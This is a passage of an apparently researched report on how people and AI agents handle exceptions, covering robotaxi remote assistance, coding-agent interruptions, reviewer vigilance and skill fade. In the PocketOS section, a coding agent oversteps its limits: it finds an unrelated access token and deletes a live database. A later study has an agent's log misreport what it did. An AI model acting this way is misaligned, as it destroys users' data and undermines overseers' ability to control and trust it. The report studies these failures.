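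This is evidence of human skill at handling exceptions, but the model was modest and carried only its own short notes from one period to the next. The researchers also didn't test whether a second model would have caught the same mistakes.

### Railways and airlines

Replanning is a much harder calculation when a railway breaks down. If 20 pairs of delayed trains each need the same piece of track, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to choose which train in each pair goes first. Many of these are impossible, and each choice affects trains further down the line. According to *DISPLIB* (2025), a library of test problems for train dispatching, no published algorithm gives good solutions to all relevant cases in the time available. Dispatchers don't necessarily find better solutions, since they only have time to consider a few options.

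In Germany, train dispatchers have mostly relied on experience or on fixed plans for particular scenarios. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) describes a system that suggests solutions for every foreseeable conflict in an area. Ideally, it would also send the chosen solution to the signal staff, who now get most of their instructions by telephone. The signal staff would then phone only with questions about decisions that depend on better local knowledge. The designers thus give most of the replanning to software but still let staff contribute information the software lacks.

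*Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) treats recovery as an optimisation problem that covers aircraft, crew and passengers together. Its review of earlier research notes the need to keep people involved in the decisions. This design requirement doesn't establish that people make better recovery plans. None of these three works seems to have compared dispatchers and software on the same disruption.

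Language models scored poorly in a test of a related job. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in realistic exchanges between pilots and controllers. The best set-up scored 0.31 out of 1 for overlap with a human controller's words. This is a weak measure, since a controller can often give a different instruction that is equally safe. It is more telling that an example transcript made eight of the nine models sound more like controllers but didn't improve the scores a separate judge gave them. The researchers recommend keeping such models out of direct control, but their test covers air traffic control in general, not recovery from disruptions.

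### Information or skill

To separate information from skill, researchers would have to test people and agents on the same exceptions, with and without the private information. None of these studies did all of that, but the car-parts results come close to an answer for one trade. If merchants were simply better forecasters than the software, the thousands of changes they made for established products should also have improved the forecasts. Overall, those changes barely affected accuracy. The large improvement came on new products, where merchants had information the software lacked. Most of the human contribution in the field studies therefore seems to come from information, and the classroom experiment adds a smaller part from judgement.

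Passing that information on is easy in some cases. A supermarket can connect its marketing calendar to its forecasting software, and the coffee planner then has nothing to add unless she can estimate the size of the increase better than the software. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) had a language model question the user about the business and pass the answers to an optimisation program. Inventory costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o, now an old model, handled both the conversation and the decisions.

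A buyer's conversation with a friend at Bosch is harder to replace. The friend may talk because they have known each other for years, and might not tell a retailer's software the same thing. This advantage could last a long time, but only for people with the right contacts, and most people who supervise agents from a screen won't have them.

Firms also lose much of what their planners know. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded why they changed forecasts, but none of the four companies the researchers visited did so effectively. If firms kept good records of these reasons, they could give them to an agent and see whether planners' overrides still raised profits.

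## Records from deployed systems: exception workloads and incidents

Company and government records can help show how often exceptions come up at work, how much time they take and who handles them. Experiments only show how agents and people respond to exceptions that a researcher has chosen. Many of the records, however, come from firms describing their own products.

### Exception rates and exception costs

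Suppose a firm processes 100 invoices. Ninety-five take a minute each and five take 20 minutes each. The exception rate is 5%, but exceptions use 100 of the 195 minutes, or 51% of the labour. In general, if a share e of cases are exceptions and each takes k times as long as a routine case, their share of the labour is

ek / (ek + 1 − e).

An agent that took over every routine invoice would save slightly less than half the labour. People would then spend all their time on exceptions, and a manager who looked only at how staff spent their day might think the number of exceptions had grown when it hadn't changed.

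A falling rate can mislead in the other direction, by overstating how much labour is saved. Suppose four of the five exceptions take 10 minutes each and the fifth takes an hour. If the agent learns to resolve the four easier ones, the rate falls by 80%, from 5% to 1%, but the time people spend on exceptions falls by only 40%, from 100 minutes to 60. Labour time also leaves out the damage from an exception that nobody catches, which can far exceed the cost of fixing it.

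### A firm where every order needed a person

*Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) examines how a large electronics manufacturer prepared customers' orders for its factories. The firm received about 100,000 orders a year, each with about 250 pieces of information. Computers chose the plants, the configuration and the production month, and the firm intended the process to run with little human help. It still employed 100 order processors to check the orders and fix errors, an average of about four orders per person per working day.

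Every order needed at least one manual step, because the software chose only the month of production and a person had to choose the week. The software also assigned parts to the wrong plant in a quarter to a half of orders. About 10% of orders had a problem in the list of components, and 2% had missing or incorrect administrative details, such as an address.

The 100% figure depends on how "exception" is defined. Strong and Miller count any case that computers can't process correctly without manual intervention. Choosing the week was part of the firm's normal procedure, so it wouldn't count as an exception in the sense used here. Two firms that do identical work could therefore report very different exception rates.

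Much of the work required no rare skill. The software used a table to assign each component to a plant, and did not apply the rule that parts for the same cabinet must come from the same plant. The order processors knew what kinds of mistakes it made, but had to scan every line of every order to find them. A programmer could have added the missing rule, and the firm was already building a replacement for the software.

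Requests for priority were harder to automate. The official policy was first come, first served, but salespeople often phoned to ask for faster treatment. The order processor weighed the size of the order, past dealings with the salesperson and an unwritten list of important customers. Strong and Miller trace exceptions like these partly to conflicting goals in sales and manufacturing, which better software would not resolve. An order processor who chose which customer to serve first was exercising, on a small scale, what Garicano calls residual decision rights.

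Although catching exceptions was their main job, the order processors also missed many of them. About 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, still contained an exception when they left the department. Factory staff caught most of these, but some reached the customer, including wrongly configured products that didn't work. The study covers one firm more than thirty years ago, and it doesn't compare people with software on the same errors.

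### How a robotaxi gets help

When a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote assistant, such as whether the car is clean or how to get round an obstacle. The assistant looks at the scene on a screen and replies, and the exchange usually takes seconds. The assistant doesn't steer, and the car doesn't have to follow the advice.

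Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each assistant on duty, and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Answering the cars' questions takes far less labour than driving them would. But the workforce that keeps the cars running also includes mechanics and depot staff, some of whom deal with exceptions too.

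Senator Edward Markey asked driverless vehicle companies how often their vehicles requested help and how often the answer changed what the vehicle did. Waymo told Markey in a letter that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolved the vast majority of their questions before a person answered. The company withheld the numbers as trade secrets. If its description is accurate, a count of requests would greatly overstate how often the cars need people.

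Comparing companies would be difficult even with the numbers. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff can, as a last resort, drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles an hour. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only advise, and that a truck pulls over safely if nobody replies. So one "session" might mean answering a quick question at one company and driving a stuck car at another. After reading the replies, Markey's office (2026) complained of "a stunning lack of transparency" in the industry.

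### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and waited for the reply.

In a timeline for California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first traffic lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m.

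This was a common-cause surge, in which one event causes many agents to raise exceptions at once. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute, however easy each question is. The questions in this case seem to have been easy. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the power cut, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. It described the confirmation requests as a precaution from the early days of the service.

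So the fleet was probably short of human attention more than driving ability. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). A fleet of ordinary taxis can't fail in quite this way, because every taxi has a driver who can decide when to cross. Human drivers have this advantage because there is one in each car, and a driverless car that doesn't need to ask a person for help has it too.

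Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stops, and The Voice of San Francisco pointed out that some cars must have stopped more than once.

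Waymo warned that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. Dividing the number of stops by the number of dark signals therefore wouldn't show how often a car failed to handle one.

The city's records show the harm better than the regulator's count, which adds one stop for a car that waited two minutes on an empty street and one for a car that blocked an ambulance. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed firefighters on their way to a burning building and to the substation. One city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes.

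Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had become a second queue of people waiting for human help, and it delayed the staff who were trying to clear the first. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

Firefighters and other emergency workers moved some of the cars. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city had documented at least four and believed its staff had not recorded others because they had more urgent work. A count of Waymo's remote assistants would not include these emergency workers. When people outside the company handle an agent's exceptions, the company's own records understate how much human work exception handling takes.

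The robotaxis also blocked one another. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, clearing such a jam may mean freeing certain cars first. This is hard if the company handles each car separately, as it does when an assistant answers one car's question and moves on to the next request.

Waymo's main remedy was a way to tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact anyone (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. City officials also wanted more staff for emergencies. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued for regulating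 how companies use remote assistance. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it can make fewer cars available when its remote staff are overloaded.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the count three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it still would not say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those times, nobody outside the company can work out the full effect of the 1,593 stops.

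### What went wrong next

The dark signals were a known problem with a fairly simple fix, but the cars had other kinds of trouble in 2026. In July, holiday gridlock drained the batteries of idling Waymos, which then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). By August the company was in 15 American cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for (The Star, 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

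Later that month, Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice on the same day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) attributes the recalls to cars entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police officers directed them by hand. Cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. In one freeway incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police on the shoulder while they were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

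Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer's instructions. This differs from a dark traffic light, where a second rule replaces the first. Both problems occurred together during the power cut, when police took over some of the dark junctions. A car that has learned to cross such junctions more decisively must therefore also notice an officer in the middle of the road.

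California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Stopping the trips prevents further incidents in closed freeway lanes but does not make the cars better at recognising those lanes. A low exception rate may therefore mean that an agent handles difficult situations well, or only that its owner keeps it out of them.

The recalls give some support to the idea that people cope better with odd situations, since most drivers know to stop for a police officer. But the eleven freeway incidents can't be converted to a rate without the number of freeway trips, and Rivers cites no matching count for human drivers. He also cites Waymo's claim that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The cars could be much safer than people overall and still be worse at responding to a police officer's wave.

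### When coding agents stop and when users stop them

Software companies can observe their agents more closely than a city can observe robotaxis. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. It measured "turns", which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

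New Claude Code users interrupted about 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also supervised the agent differently. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so a new user can refuse a bad step without interrupting. Users who no longer approve each step can only correct the agent by stopping it. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic thinks part of the difference in interruptions may also come from people finding more exceptions as they learn what to look for.

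Many interruptions had nothing to do with a failure. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and 500,000 completed turns by why the agent stopped. The table shows the most common reasons for each.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
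| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user already had enough help | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions came from users who had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Users clearly knew something the agent didn't know or had got wrong only in the 32% of interruptions where they added context or a correction. Of the agent's own stops, 23% were about access or approval. Better coding skills wouldn't prevent those, though users could prevent many by granting wider permissions in advance.

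Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users stopped it. This is consistent with the agent having some sense of when it is unsure. But Anthropic acknowledges that these results don't show the agent stopped at the right moments, and the models tested in HiL-Bench often failed to do so.

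Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of improvement than a falling intervention rate alone, which could also mean that people had stopped paying attention. The data cover only one company's staff, who had presumably also become better at using their own product.

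### Nine seconds at PocketOS

We can learn little from averages like these about the rare case in which an agent should have stopped and didn't. On 24 April 2026, Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the Cursor coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, based on Crane's public account and an interview with him.

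The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of a system, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It had no permission to do that, so it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token allowed almost any operation at PocketOS's hosting provider, including deletion. The volume had the same name in the staging and live systems, and the agent's command destroyed the live database along with its backup. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups.

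The agent easily noticed the explicit fault and thought of another way forward, but its new plan was bad and used authority that nobody had meant to give it. A person in the same position could have asked Crane for the right credentials. By the rule given earlier for when to ask, even a tiny chance of deleting a company's records justifies a short question.

Crane was at his computer, but the incident took nine seconds, so he had no chance to act. He seems to have realised something was wrong only when text messages arrived about systems going down. Crane complained that the provider required no confirmation and didn't restrict the token to one environment. Either safeguard might have prevented the loss, and a backup that the same command couldn't reach would have. He also said he had given the agent explicit safety rules. This is one side's account, and Crane had reason to stress his suppliers'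 failings, but the sequence of events fits a wider pattern. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that in most cases of unintended action it had found, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Incidents like this one show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. If the PocketOS agent had asked for the missing credentials, Crane would have supplied them and nobody would have written about it. Claude Code does ask in many such cases, since requests for credentials or access made up 12% of its stops. Nobody announces it when an agent finds a safe way around a fault, either. Published incidents are therefore almost entirely failures, and a collection of them would look much the same whether agents recovered 90% of the time or 99.9%.

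The incidents still matter. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface looked irreversible. A poor choice in most of the others wastes some time, but PocketOS lost its database through a single action. An agent can therefore have an excellent record of handling exceptions and still be too dangerous to use a powerful access token unsupervised.

### Whether exceptions shrink, shift or grow

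The number of exceptions is the number of cases multiplied by the exception rate, and as automation spreads, the number of cases often rises while the rate falls. If interventions had fallen for every Claude Code user as they did for Anthropic's staff, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the number of sessions doubled, total interventions would have risen by 22%. Anthropic says the product's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Waymo reports fewer requests per mile, but its fleet grew by about half between February and November. Neither company has published the figures needed to tell whether people now handle more exceptions in total.

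The rate of a particular kind of exception usually falls once a company understands the cause. Waymo's cars no longer need to send a query about every dark signal in a power cut, and the electronics firm Strong and Miller described could have stopped assigning parts to the wrong plant by updating its software. But the fix doesn't always hold. Waymo's cars got stuck in the November storm even though the company had already issued a recall over flooding earlier in 2026.

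New kinds of exceptions also keep appearing, partly because companies put agents to work in more places. Robotaxis, for example, don't encounter rolling roadblocks until they use freeways. Strong and Miller identified a source that doesn't depend on expansion: a firm changes its products, plants and rules while its software stays the same, so staff have more to correct each year. An agent that reads the current rules before each task would fall behind more slowly than 1995 software, as long as someone writes the changes down.

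The records therefore fit Gray and Suri's moving frontier better than a steady decline to zero. They also suggest that the exceptions left for people will be less evenly spread over time. Cars that handle single dark signals, flat batteries or closed roads by themselves will send few requests on an ordinary day. Most requests will come when something has gone wrong across a whole city, and the people who answer them may have had little to do for weeks.

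## How well people perform when they are the fallback

Once agents do the routine work, the person who steps in to handle an exception will have less recent practice and little knowledge of what led up to the problem. That person will be more like a robotaxi assistant who has had little to do for weeks than a taxi driver who has been on the road all morning. People who expect humans to stay good at handling exceptions often picture someone like the taxi driver.

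### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why being the fallback is so difficult. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers controlled the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong.

Bainbridge argues that the designer automates whatever can be specified and leaves the operator with the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate", which include the hardest cases. The operator also gets less practice. Someone who ran the plant well by hand may become clumsy after months of watching a computer do it, and may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own overcorrection. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose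 skills the next generation would not have.

Operators who take over also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, which nobody can do before an emergency. Operators can't solve this by watching constantly, since research on vigilance found that even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions.

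Bainbridge argues that people can get worse at hard tasks when they no longer do the easy ones. This is a problem for any argument that gives people and machines the tasks each does best, as the Fitts list does, because such arguments treat human skill as fixed. In the earlier example of comparative advantage, a person could resolve two exceptions an hour whether or not they still processed orders.

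She still expected people to keep a substantial role, because some tasks would cost too much to automate and the public would not accept dangerous systems with nobody in charge. Better human performance was not one of her reasons, so her view is closer to the economic and institutional readings of the claim than to the capability reading.

### Whether skill fades

Researchers can study the effects of lost practice in colonoscopy because doctors can work with software that points out possible polyps and then work without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in four Polish centres. They compared only colonoscopies performed without the software, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from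 28.4% to 22.4%.

The drop is worrying, but the researchers did not randomise the doctors or patients, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of it. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

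| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a small loss of skill but not one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different growths. The software hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another colonoscopy study as reassuring too.

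The medical evidence for skill loss is mixed. The studies also tested a milder change than the one Bainbridge had in mind, because the doctors kept examining patients themselves. A purchasing clerk who supervises agents might stop placing orders, and these studies can't show how quickly the clerk's skill would fade.

### Watching for something rare

The evidence on attention is more consistent. In a typical experiment, people look at one picture after another and report whether each contains a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same pattern in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

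People may miss rare targets largely because they are bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the pictures. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

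If reviewing agents' work resembles these searches, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 50% to 1%, and its reviewer misses errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. In 1,000 pieces of work, the reviewer would catch 465 of 500 errors before the improvement and 7 of 10 after it. The better agent would still leave far fewer errors undetected, 3 instead of 35, but the firm would be paying someone to check 1,000 pieces of work to find seven errors.

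### Taking over in seconds

Partly automated cars are a test of whether people who have been watching a machine can act in time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on takeover time, defined as the time between the car's request for help and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases with an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little.

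Conditions greatly affect how quickly drivers take over from automation. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they had been using a handheld device. But a fast response isn't necessarily a good one. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little time tend to overreact.

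Real cars don't always give drivers enough time to take over. In the tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned the driver about half a second before leaving their lane, roughly a fifth of the average takeover time.

When automation fails without warning, even people who are watching the road may not intervene in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments in which 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. A car in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. All 21 had reported high trust in the automation, and they had seen the object but had not understood that they needed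 to act.

A display can help drivers see what the car has missed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulator where the car failed without warning. Some saw a coloured box around each object the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Others saw the car's planned path, both displays, or neither. The boxes did most to improve drivers' reported awareness of the situation, which seemed to improve their takeovers. The planned path did more to build trust, which is a doubtful benefit because the drivers who crashed on the test track had trusted the car.

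### Checking an agent's work

Office workers usually have more than three seconds, but they also miss silent failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people who knew some Python each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were told that the check covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent before moving on.

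Participants easily handled the faults that the check exposed, but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference is probably time spent making the repair.

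A catch rate of 39% would weaken Gorman's case for human checkers. In his example, lowering the rate from 90% to 39% would cut the chance of completing five steps without an uncaught error from about 95% to 73%. But the experiment focused on hard-to-see defects, and a reviewer would catch more of a normal mix of errors.

Skill at the underlying work mattered more than experience with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. This fits Bainbridge's worry, because a company that moves staff from programming to supervision may take away the practice that makes them good supervisors.

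People also seemed to learn from their mistakes. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, though general practice may have contributed. Attention may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs repeating.

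Reviewers at work might do worse than these participants, because a third of the experiment's tasks had a silent defect and a good agent's work would have them far less often. They might also do better, since they know their own projects and are affected by the result.

A clearer account of what the agent did may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the order contained only two. When participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

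The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This study and the one by Dissanayake and colleagues show that human reviewers are unreliable, but neither seems to have given the same checks to a second agent, so they don't show that AI reviewers are better.

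### Who should have the last word

Whether a person improves a decision depends largely on whether the person or the AI would have decided better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

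When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern, with accuracy in each case:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference.

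The AI in these experiments is old, and the tasks were mostly choices between fixed options, not rare emergencies. But the results suggest that giving a person the final decision can make outcomes worse once an agent has better judgment, unless the person knows something the agent doesn't, as the car-parts buyers did about new products.

### Do agents make their overseers worse?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to agents, using existing research and reporting no new experiment. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, agents produce more text and actions than anyone can follow and keep asking for approval, so users stop reading what they approve. They also argue that people who rely on agents gradually lose the critical thinking and knowledge of the work that they need to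 catch mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could unintentionally make the problem worse. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and a developer treats the approval as a sign of good work, training will reward smooth plans over sound ones. Users would then find it even easier to approve later agents' plans without thinking. The researchers present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

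The research they rely on varies in strength. For lasting loss of skill, they cite the Polish colonoscopy study, whose finding the Norwegian trial did not confirm, and what they call "initial evidence" of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. For developers' habits, they cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which shares an author, Passi, with their own paper. That study found that developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It is exploratory and qualitative, but the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* behaved in much the same way.

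There is good evidence that people oversee agents badly, but much weaker evidence that overseeing agents erodes their skills over the years. Better working conditions could help quickly if the trouble is mainly inattention and poor information, but if people are losing their skills, they will need regular practice without the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both software and working practices. Software could prompt users to record their own view before showing the agent's recommendation, group related actions into one review, and automate checks that don't need judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them do some of the work unaided, and stop rewarding them for how much they approve. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift.

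Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output to test whether the reviewer catches them, and a miss could prompt a break or retraining. This would measure the reviewer's performance, which few employers can do now, but there is reason to doubt that it would improve that performance much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra test cases was no better than having two people screen each image. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it.

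Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. *Looks Fine to Me* gives the objection some support, since people did better in the second round, soon after learning what they had missed. At work, however, a reviewer may not learn of a silent defect for months, if ever.

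### Two emergencies in the air

People sometimes perform very well when they step in. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety engineers treat variation in how people act as a liability to control, even though few of their solutions would work without it. Two emergencies on highly automated Airbus airliners in 2009 show what human flexibility can achieve and how it can fail. Each crew had only a few minutes to respond.

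On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took over the controls from his first officer, judged that he couldn't reach a runway, and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people on board survived.

The crew had no procedure that fitted their situation. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, the checklist for losing both engines assumed that the aircraft was at high altitude, and the pilots had time for only part of it. A person did the replanning, but automation made the new plan safer to carry out. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it. This kept the electrical power on, so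 the software that prevents a stall kept working. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the aircraft's speed. Just before touchdown, the software limited how far he could raise the nose.

Investigators later had pilots try Sullenberger's flight in a simulator. Some who turned back immediately reached a runway, but the aircraft crashed in a test that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and decide what to do. Sullenberger's decision would have looked like a mistake if the human baseline had come from pilots who already knew what was coming.

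On 1 June, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. An alarm sounded for almost a minute, but the crew never seem to have understood that they were in a stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

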